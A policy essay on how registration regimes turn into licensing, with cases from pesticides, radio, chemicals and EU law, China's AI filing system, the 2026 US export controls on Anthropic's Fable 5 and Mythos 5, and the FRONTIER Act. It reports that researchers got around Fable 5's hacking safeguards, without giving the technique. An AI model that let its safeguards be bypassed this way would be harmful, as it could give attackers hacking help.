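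Large concludes that these cases exposed three weaknesses. The law gave the public no clear way to take part, its standards for cancelling a product were vague, and it relied on labels to prevent harm. A farmer could follow the label's instructions for spraying a field and the chemical could still drift into a river.

In October 1972, Congress rewrote the federal pesticide law, turning registration into a licence but keeping the name. *A Practitioner's Guide to the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act* (Fisher, Winik and colleagues, 1994) explains that the new law directed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had taken over pesticide regulation in 1970, not to register products that caused unreasonable harm to the environment. The law also covered sales within a single state and let the agency restrict who could use a product.

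EPA used its power to refuse registration. It reported registering 2,804 new products and denying applications for 3,812 others in the fiscal year ending June 1974. Some of the rejected manufacturers may have corrected their applications and reapplied, so the figures don't show how many products EPA kept off the market permanently. But under the 1947 rule, a persistent manufacturer could have registered any of the rejected products.

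The agency did much worse with pesticides already on sale. Congress had told it to review all of them within four years. *FIFRA Amendments* (1977) described the agency's internal pesticide operations as in a "chaotic state". A year later, Congress replaced the missed deadline with an instruction to proceed as quickly as practicable. It also allowed products to be registered conditionally while some data were still missing, which moved the system partway back from strict approval. Fisher and colleagues report that in 1988 Congress set a new nine-year timetable for the older ingredients. Even on that schedule, the review would end about 25 years after Congress first ordered it.

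### Radio

The radio law of 1912 required a licence, but the government could not refuse one to an applicant who met the law's conditions, so in practice the law was much closer to registration than to licensing. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, Congress had written the law for telegraph messages sent by radio, before commercial stations existed.

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, tried to apply the licensing law more strictly. The Intercity Radio Company had sent telegraph messages from New York under government licences since January 1920. When its last licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused to issue another, and the company sued. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc.* (1923), the D.C. Circuit ruled that Hoover had to assign the company a wavelength, however crowded the airwaves were. The court relied partly on the Senate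 committee chairman's explanation of the law. A summary of the case quotes the chairman as saying that it was "compulsory" for the Secretary to issue licences on application.

He could still tell each station which frequency to use and when, but he soon lost that power too. In 1926, a federal court ruled that he could not punish Zenith, a radio manufacturer with its own station, for ignoring the terms of its licence. The Justice Department then agreed. Stations could now choose their own frequencies, hours and transmission power, and their signals interfered with each other. New stations opened, and some of their owners claimed a property right in their wavelengths.

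Within a year, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission that could grant a licence for up to three years, and only if this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The Act ended broadcasters' old rights and, according to the U.S. Code, protected holders of the old licences from its penalties for only 60 days. This was a much harsher transition than drug companies received in 1962.

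The new power grew well beyond preventing interference. In 1941, the commission's successor, the Federal Communications Commission, decided not to license stations that had certain contracts with national networks. It cited baseball's 1939 World Series, which many stations could not broadcast because their contracts allowed only one network's programmes. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943. Refusals were also hard to challenge. According to the Federal Judicial Center, one expert in 1938 called the chances of a successful appeal "infinitesimal", though the courts were then becoming stricter about evidence. An AI law that let officials refuse a model in "the public interest" could likewise lead them to regulate a developer's business as well as the model's safety.

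Congress had to act because two nearby stations can't use the same frequency at the same time, but this scarcity doesn't fully explain why it chose licensing. In 1959, the economist Ronald Coase argued that the government could have defined rights to frequencies and sold them, as it does with land. In *The Modern Stentors*, Rosen (1980) rejects the idea that progressive reformers imposed licensing on business. Many broadcasters wanted a regulator, because an established station had much to lose if a newcomer could drown it out.

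### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required manufacturers to give EPA 90 days' notice before making a new chemical. EPA could extend the review by another 90 days, but if it did nothing, production could begin. To demand tests or limit a chemical's use, EPA had to find that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it. It had to make this finding with very little evidence, because the law did not require companies to test a chemical before sending the notice. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, and that EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 chemicals it had reviewed.

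The second figure could mean that nearly nine in ten new chemicals were harmless enough to ignore, or that EPA couldn't justify a restriction without data it had no easy way to get. An outsider couldn't tell which from the notices alone.

Congress changed the rule in June 2016. EPA must now decide whether each new chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer has to wait for the answer. If the agency concludes that it lacks the information to decide, it must restrict the chemical. If it misses the deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start production.

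Several pressures, rather than a single disaster, led to this change. Several states had passed their own restrictions on chemicals. In 1991 a court had struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban, which convinced many people that the 1976 law was too weak even against a proven danger. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, supported the reform because it wanted one national system instead of many state rules and hoped that stronger federal review would restore public confidence in chemicals. The House of Representatives passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12.

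Reviews then became much slower than the law intended. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that EPA had finished fewer than one in ten reviews within 90 days from 2017 to 2022. EPA said it lacked staff, and Congress had changed the rule without making sure the agency had enough people to carry it out. Before 2016, the same shortage could have let unstudied chemicals into production, but now it delays harmless chemicals along with dangerous ones.

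### Telecoms and data protection in Europe

When European countries opened their telecoms markets to competition in the 1990s, many required each new company to obtain an individual licence. A 1997 EU directive required governments to prefer general rules but still allowed individual licences in many cases. A company that wanted to operate across Europe could face a different procedure, fee and set of conditions in every country.

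The Authorisation Directive of 2002 replaced these licences with a general authorisation. Any company that followed the published rules could offer a network or service. A government could require companies to notify it, but could ask only for basic details and could not make them wait for a decision. Companies still had to meet obligations such as consumer protection, and a regulator could stop one that seriously and repeatedly broke the rules. This was simple notification backed by negative licensing.

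After governments stopped requiring a licence to run a telephone network, they could still grant individual rights to use scarce radio frequencies and telephone numbers, so they kept control over the parts of the industry where one company could interfere with another. Dropping the licence was also easier because regulators knew the main risks of running a network. By contrast, officials who prefer to register AI models first and license them later usually say they do so because the risks are still poorly understood.

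Data protection is a different kind of reversal because the EU removed the filing requirement. Its 1995 Data Protection Directive generally required organisations to notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer. They had to describe the purpose, the kinds of data and who would receive them, and the authority kept a public register. Countries could exempt routine uses, but riskier uses had to be checked before they began. Some countries went further, and France required its authority's permission for certain sensitive uses.

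By the time the General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in May 2018, almost every business had a computer and a customer list. The European Commission estimated that notifications cost companies €130 million a year. The regulation's preamble says that the duty to notify had created a burden but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". An authority with many thousands of similar forms had little chance of spotting an important one.

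Organisations must now keep their own records and show them to the authority if it asks. They must also assess the dangers of any use that is likely to be highly risky before it begins. If they can't find a way to reduce a high risk, they must consult the authority, which normally has up to eight weeks to give advice and can extend this by six weeks. Most organisations therefore file less than before, but the riskiest uses get closer attention.

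This is a warning against registers that cover too much, but it applies only weakly to frontier AI, because a register of about ten developers would not overwhelm officials with paperwork. The European experience would become much more relevant if falling costs brought thousands of models above a fixed compute threshold.

### What caused the changes

Disasters alone don't explain why registration became permission. Thalidomide made people demand a stricter drug law, but Congress already had Kefauver's bill to amend and pass. The result might have been different if nobody had drafted a remedy. The pesticide changes came without any single accident, after a book, a scientific report and embarrassment at a department created enough pressure.

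In both the pesticide and radio cases, the law put officials in charge of approvals without giving them the power to refuse. Hoover had to issue licences for stations that he knew would interfere with others, and the Department of Agriculture had to register products that it considered unsafe. Both therefore had a strong reason to ask Congress for more power, and specific examples of why they needed it. The same could happen with AI. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly expected a registry to help governments decide whether stricter rules were necessary, but the registry's staff would gain authority if governments decided they were.

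The Intercity ruling took away a power that Hoover had been using informally, which made the gap in the law obvious. The DDT rulings, by contrast, gave environmental groups a way to force a reluctant government to use powers it already had. In each case, Congress replaced the law within four years of the latest ruling.

Companies sometimes supported permission requirements. Established broadcasters wanted protection from interference, and chemical companies wanted the public to trust their products. Large AI developers might support licensing for similar reasons, particularly if hospitals and banks began to demand official assurance before buying a model. Their support would not show that licensing was safer, because a costly approval process can also keep out smaller competitors.

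Europe had more ordinary reasons for easing its telecoms licensing and data protection notification requirements. Differences between national licences obstructed the single market in telecoms, and data protection authorities received more notifications than they could use. In both cases, the EU was also replacing the old law for other reasons, so legislators had a convenient opportunity to remove the burden. Without such an opportunity, a useless filing duty can survive for a long time because few people care enough to repeal it.

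### What the cases can't show

These six regimes can't show how often registration turns into permission, or permission into registration, because all six are examples of regimes that changed. The four American regimes that became stricter would be 40% of a group of 10 similar regimes, but only 2% of a group of 200. Nobody appears to have published a study that tracks what happened to all the registers and notice rules created in a given period.

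Some registration and notification regimes have not turned into licensing. Since the 1970s, American merger law has let most deals proceed after a waiting period, and researchers can still begin a drug trial if the FDA doesn't object. Company registration has remained a record-keeping system for much longer in many countries. Congress created the register of drug factories in 1962 and enacted the approval system at the same time, so the one did not grow out of the other.

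In 2015, the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons looked for American states that had abolished an occupational licence, and found only eight cases in about 40 years. This suggests that licensing requirements are hard to remove once people have invested in meeting them. The licensing of barbers and interior designers is a poor guide to frontier AI, though, and the study doesn't show how often registration of an occupation became licensing.

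McKernon and colleagues cite several precedents for their AI registry, including American registers of medical products, nuclear materials and dangerous biological agents, and the EU's register of chemicals. But several of these belong to systems that also require permission. The EU, for example, requires special authorisation for chemicals of high concern. These precedents show that governments find registers useful alongside stricter rules. They provide much less evidence that a register works well without such rules, or that governments would not add them later.

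A proper study would have to follow both little-known and famous registers for decades. For its first 40 years, the 1976 chemicals law let companies proceed if the regulator did not respond. A researcher who stopped following it in 2015 would have classified it as a notice regime that never came to require permission.

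## How notice turned into approval for AI in China and the United States

American chemicals law took 40 years to turn notice into approval, but the change has come much faster with AI. Companies at first filed with China's internet regulator after launching a service, but within about a year and a half chatbot developers were waiting for its approval. In the United States, the government forced a developer to withdraw two new models ten days after a voluntary scheme for sharing such models began. No legislature in either country has voted to license frontier models, and people still disagree about whether the American events amount to licensing.

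### China's filing system

China's first filing requirement covered recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos and posts that people see online. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German research institute MERICS, dates the rule to December 2021 and attributes it to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies. The rule took effect in March 2022 and applied to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company had ten working days after launch to describe its algorithm and submit a self-assessment. With the service already running, the CAC then had 30 working days to register a complete filing or explain why it would not.

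In April 2023, a month after Baidu announced its chatbot Ernie Bot, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have made companies apply for a security assessment before offering such a service to the public. The final Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, still require an assessment and an algorithm filing, but they omit the word "before" from that clause. Companies still waited for official approval. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, the same day that several other approved companies launched their chatbots.

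A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public now goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests the service against a technical standard and writes up the results.
2. It files twice, sending the algorithm filing to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to the provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing". AI products that don't generate content need only the algorithm filing.
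3. Officials review the generative AI filing, and if they accept it, the CAC adds the service to its published list.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

The required tests make the filing more than record-keeping. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which sets out how companies should carry out the assessment they submit. A company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". These thresholds mostly concern what a chatbot may say, so they provide little evidence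 about whether a similar filing could catch a model that helps someone make a virus.

The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in the state newspaper China Daily, and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore accepted 238 services in 2024 and 446 in 2025. Another 48 followed in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports 72 more in March and April, which brings the total to 868.

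These figures show that the CAC can process hundreds of filings a year, but they count only successful ones. They don't include how many companies applied, how long they waited or how many gave up. The algorithm rule's limit of 30 working days gives applicants little protection, because it applies only to complete filings and officials decide what is complete.

China has a lighter route for products built on a model already on the list. According to Digital Policy Alert, a company that connects its product to such a model through an API only has to register with the local office. Companies had registered 481 applications this way by the end of February 2026. The lighter route saves the makers of small applications from repeating the model developer's work. It also gives them a strong reason to choose a listed model, much as McKernon and colleagues want business customers to do.

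A foreign reader could not tell from the legal text alone that this is an approval system. Digital Policy Alert classifies it as a "business registration requirement". Companies wait for a number before launching because the same regulator can order a service to suspend operations, and few would take that risk. The system has the same gap as the 2024 registry design. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory that uses a powerful model only for its own research does not have to file.

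### The American order of 2 June

In the United States, the shift began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In May, several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the federal government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft gave officials up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14.

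Under the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who receive the model early. The order gave agencies 60 days to design this framework.

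The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. The order doesn't limit how long only the partners may have access, so a developer that follows every step could wait much longer than a month to release the model to the public.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. An official could not cite the order as authority to stop a release, but could still use any other law that seemed to apply. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden found no penalty for developers that stay out of the framework, but warned that these developers might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

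### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders. Officials already knew about the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* cites several sources who said officials had told the company that the release would be the order's first test case.

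Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

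The two sides give different accounts of that day. A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything, and said officials had first asked it, without giving details, to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

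They also disagree about how dangerous the technique was. Administration officials said it unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) responds that several weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claims are specific enough for others to check. The government has not published an equivalent analysis.

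The letter's legal ground was the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Without that explanation, Anthropic did not know what it had to fix.

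The government relaxed the controls in two stages, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrawing the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, but did not promise to wait for permission to release them.

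### OpenAI's limited preview

While those controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release as "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch.

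Reports differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. If officials could remove names from the list, OpenAI was asking for permission rather than just giving notice.

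OpenAI also wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders. The company called the preview a short-term step and the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

The broad release came on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Two days earlier, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI later said that it had received one, according to Fortune (2026). Altman described his talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a "collaborative back and forth".

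### The unpublished framework and the Super Intelligence Force

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in early August the administration finished the framework that the June order called for but declined to publish it. Several senators had written to ask for details. A new developer deciding whether to take part would want to know how officials choose trusted partners and what happens on day 31. Still, a voluntary scheme needs published rules less than a compulsory one, because a developer that dislikes it can stay out.

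On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. The force will review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and recommend better ways to respond "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

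That assignment would keep the arrangement that emerged in June, in which developers tell the government about their models and officials respond using their existing powers. It could still lead to legislation, because Clayton has said the group will consider what Congress might do. But Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and nothing released at the Force's launch gave it authority over developers.

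Clayton said the Force had 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the government's proper role. The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. So in December 2026, developers were still working under the June order and had no public rule on when the government would ask them to wait.

### Whether this is de facto licensing

De facto licensing means that developers wait for official approval although no law requires them to. China's filing system and the two American cases give different answers to the questions that distinguish licensing from lighter regimes:

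| Question | China's generative AI filing | The letter to Anthropic | The GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may the developer do before officials agree? | Build and test, but not launch to the public | Serve only users it knows to be American | By law, release the model; in practice, serve a small group |
| Does silence mean yes? | No | No | By law, yes; in practice, OpenAI waited for an answer |
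| What are the grounds for refusal? | Failure to meet content and security standards | National security, with a reference to foreign military intelligence | None published |
| Who has to prove what? | The company submits test results | The company must apply for a licence | No formal rule |

The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement outright, although only for foreign users and only for 18 days, so it was not de facto licensing. The release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition much better, because OpenAI waited until officials agreed even though no law stopped it from launching the model on 26 June.

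In an article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, Adam Conner argues that the government's actions together have the same effect as a licensing system. Officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when it may be released to the public. Conner thinks the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. He also warns that an administration could abuse an unwritten system, for example by naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's, or by approving one company's model while delaying a competitor's. He doesn't claim that either has happened. But the Defense Department was already in court with Anthropic over whether the company was a "supply chain risk", which gave people reason to doubt that safety was the only motive.

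The best case for the administration is that it responded to a specific security problem. Officials had a report that outsiders had bypassed the safeguards on a model with unusual hacking abilities, and they acted under laws meant to keep such abilities from foreign militaries. A member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Both companies had worked with federal testers for some time, and neither lost a model permanently. Conner concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

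This is a reasonable defence of the decision to act on 12 June, but it explains less well why the controls applied to every foreign national when the stated concern was foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. The defence also does not cover GPT-5.6, since nobody has published evidence that its safeguards had failed.

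Two cases in one month don't prove that there is a lasting system. If a developer gave the government its 30 days, heard nothing and released its model, and officials then took no action against the developer, that would show the June order was working as written.

### How a power held in reserve changes a voluntary request

At a hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the process in the June order, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer is the clearest official description of the arrangement, in which the government asks developers to cooperate and can use export law to penalize those that refuse.

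The threat of a ban can persuade a developer to delay a release even when a ban is unlikely, if the ban would be long. Suppose officials ask for a 13-day delay, the length of OpenAI's preview, and might ban the model after launch if the developer refuses. If each day off the market costs the same, a developer that expected an 18-day ban, like Anthropic's, should agree to the delay only if it thought the chance of a ban was above 72% (13 divided by 18). If it feared a six-month ban, it should agree even if the chance was only about 7%. Neither figure includes angry customers or the civil and criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened in his letter, which would make refusing even less attractive.

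The length of the possible ban therefore matters more than whether officials are likely to impose one. Anthropic did not know on 12 June that it would get its models back within three weeks. Export law sets no time limit on such a ban. Kessler said that a letter of this kind doesn't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments that ordinary licence applications receive. The bureau can act within hours, and the company has to negotiate while its model is offline.

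The courts offered little protection. Legion LegalTech, a software company whose platform was built on Fable 5, sued on 23 June to overturn the letter. It argued that the government had exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane, so no judge ruled on whether the government had that power. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most of these decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution, but not just that their reasoning was poor. A developer that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model may also prefer not to sue.

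China's regulator has less need to rely on another agency's powers, because its rules on generative AI let it suspend a service directly. An American agency that only keeps a register has no such power. Developers would judge the register by what other agencies could do with the information in it. An honest entry about a model's hacking abilities, for example, might prompt another export-control letter.

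### Whether a statute would restrain the practice or entrench it

Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure of any restrictions, court review and possibly a congressional vote to reverse them. The administration seems less interested. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases, but he told the same hearing that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

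Suppose a statute along these lines had been in force in June. It lets officials suspend a model that gives attackers substantially more help than existing tools do. Officials must put their technical finding in writing within two days, and the suspension lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it. The Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June. But Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could find the same flaws, would have been directly relevant to the legal test, and the suspension would have ended on 26 June unless the government persuaded a judge that the defence was wrong.

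That is only four days before the controls ended. Other developers would have benefited more. OpenAI could have read the finding and checked GPT-5.6 for the same weakness before launch. If it had refused to delay the launch, it would have risked a ban of at most two weeks unless a judge approved a longer one. By the calculation above, a developer facing a 14-day ban should agree to a 13-day delay only if it thinks a ban is almost certain.

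The automatic end date would help more than a right to sue. Legion filed its case 11 days after the letter, and the controls ended a week later. Even if the court had ruled within a month, its decision would have come too late for anyone who needed the model in June.

The argument that a statute would entrench the practice is also strong. In June, the government had to stretch an old law to stop a model, and its lawyers risked losing in court. A statute would remove that risk and create an office whose daily work would be deciding on releases. Developers might also keep waiting after the deadline passed, as merging companies do when they sign timing agreements with the American antitrust agencies. China's algorithm rule included a deadline and a duty to give reasons, but the filing for chatbots still became an approval.

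Which effect is stronger depends mostly on what happens to the government's older powers. If Congress copied the clause in the June order that leaves all existing authority intact, officials could suspend a model for 14 days under the new statute and then send an export letter when the time ran out. They could therefore avoid the new safeguards by using the older powers. To restrain the practice, the statute would have to be the only way to stop a model's release inside the United States, and export controls would have to target particular countries or users. The Center for American Progress comes close to this by asking that its safeguards apply whatever authority the government uses. If the statute were the only route, officials might be unable to act on a danger that its grounds don't cover, so it would need an emergency clause with a very short time limit.

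Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department could publish a control that describes the abilities it worries about, instead of writing privately to one company at a time. This easier first step would not need Congress, and it would let every developer test its model against the same description before launch. Congress may first move in the other direction by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. That would strengthen the department's legal basis for another private letter like the one it sent to Anthropic.

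## Building a registry that can later be turned into licensing

A legislature can start with a registry and still prepare for stricter regulation. American pesticide and radio officials got the power to refuse applications only after years of trouble, and in June 2026 the government used export law against Anthropic because it had no power designed for AI models. A legislature can prepare by deciding which powers the registry's agency has from the start, which it can add by itself, and which need another vote.

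### Six powers and where they come from

The table lists the additions that can turn a registry into a licensing system, from lightest to heaviest. A legislature doesn't have to add them in this order.

| Added power | Effect on a developer that has filed | Could an agency add it by rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for more information | It has more to report but can still release its model | Yes, if the law lets the agency add questions |
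| Conditions on registration | It must also meet a standard, such as a level of security for the model's weights | Only if the law lets the agency set standards |
| Waiting period | It must hold off for a fixed time | Rarely, though an agency that sets filing dates could require a report 30 days before release |
| Suspension | It can lose the right to operate after it has started | No |
| Refusal on stated grounds | Officials can stop it from starting | No |
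| Approval before release | It can't release the model until officials agree | No |

American agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, so the wording of the first law can determine how far officials may go later. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as printed by the US House of Representatives, requires a large developer to file its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The official in charge may prescribe the "form and manner" of the filing, but probably couldn't use that power to add a question about compute. The bill also lets developers wait until the day of release to publish the report on a new model, so the official couldn't demand it a month earlier.

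The same official would have much more freedom over safety frameworks. The bill gives the official 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks and then requires a review every year, so the requirements could become demanding without another vote in Congress. A developer that didn't meet them would stay on the register but could face a court order and a fine of up to $1 million a day.

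Officials can also make requests without a statute or rule. No federal statute requires frontier developers to undergo external safety audits, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### How the register of food facilities gained a power to suspend

The closest American model for a gradual upgrade is the register of food facilities. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress worried that terrorists might poison food, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required most businesses that make, process, pack or store food for Americans to register with the FDA. They had to give little more than names, addresses and, if the FDA asked, types of food. The register was meant to help officials trace contaminated food quickly. The Act also stated that it did not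 authorise the FDA to require an application, a review or a licence.

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 allowed the FDA to suspend a food facility's registration. The FDA may do so when food from the facility has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death, and the facility either caused the problem or handled the food when it knew, or had reason to know, of the danger. Nobody may sell food from a suspended facility in the United States, even within a single state. The facility can have a hearing within two business days and then propose a plan to fix the problem, which the FDA must review within 14 days. Only the head of the FDA may order a suspension.

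Congress left the sentence about licences in place, so a new food factory can still open without the FDA's approval. By the test used for AI registries, this is negative licensing. The 2011 law also required facilities to renew their registration every two years and agree to inspections, and it required most of them to write plans for preventing contamination. These duties affect far more businesses than the power to suspend does. The FDA has also added to the filing by rule, deciding in 2016 that facilities would have to supply a unique identifier, which makes duplicate and false entries easier to find.

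The FDA first suspended a registration in November 2012. Salmonella in peanut butter from Sunland, a company in New Mexico, had made about 40 people ill, and inspectors found that the company had shipped nut butter from several batches after its own tests detected the bacteria. In 2014 the FDA suspended Roos Foods, a Delaware cheese maker, after an outbreak of listeria. The FDA seems to have publicly announced only a handful of suspensions, although the register lists well over 100,000 facilities.

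That makes food registration a good example of an upgrade that stopped well short of licensing. But the small number of suspensions doesn't measure the effect of the power to suspend, because a company that expects a suspension will often recall its food or close the plant first. The FDA can also order recalls and detain food.

Two differences make the example less reassuring for AI. Inspectors can swab a factory for salmonella, but experts still disagree about what a model's score on a virology test means. The Sunland case also depended on test results that the company had never put in its registration. The FDA found them because it could inspect the plant. An AI agency with the power to suspend but no right to inspect might never learn that it had grounds for a suspension.

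### What the July FRONTIER Act would allow

The FRONTIER Act would keep its register separate from its power to stop models. A large developer would have to renew its filing every year, and by the day of any material change, or pay a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. The official could not refuse or cancel the filing because of what a model can do. The power to stop a model is in a different part of the bill and covers every frontier developer, including laboratories that have no revenue and never had to register.

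Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The company would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the evaluator would have seven more days to judge them. A bad report would not stop a release, and the bill sets no fine for failing the assessment. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

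The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* supports this arrangement because it draws on the industry's specialists and leaves the department to intervene only in extreme cases. But the evaluators might have more power than the bill intends. A very large developer must have an evaluator, and an evaluator can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it had warned about the problem. Evaluators would therefore have a good reason to turn away risky clients. If every evaluator refused a developer, that developer would be breaking the law every day it operated, and the bill gives it no way to appeal a refusal.

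The Secretary's emergency orders could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on the invented company Ostler on 1 March 2027:

- Ostler could ask for a hearing until 11 March.
- If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April.
- The order would lapse on 15 April at the latest, unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order based on written findings.
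- A final order issued on 15 April would lapse on 14 July, but the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings and no limit on the number of renewals.

Before the final order, a court could hear only a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. Ostler might therefore wait 45 days before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right. The controls on Anthropic in June lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge considering the facts.

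The bill would address another weakness of the June episode by making these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not let an order lapse and then send an export-control letter for the same reason, but they might give a different one. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and an official who couldn't prove a catastrophic risk could cite that instead.

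The high threshold also means that officials would learn of some incidents without having the power to order a suspension. As *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, developers would have to report a loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. They would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have justified a suspension only if officials had also found a risk of harm on the scale the bill requires.

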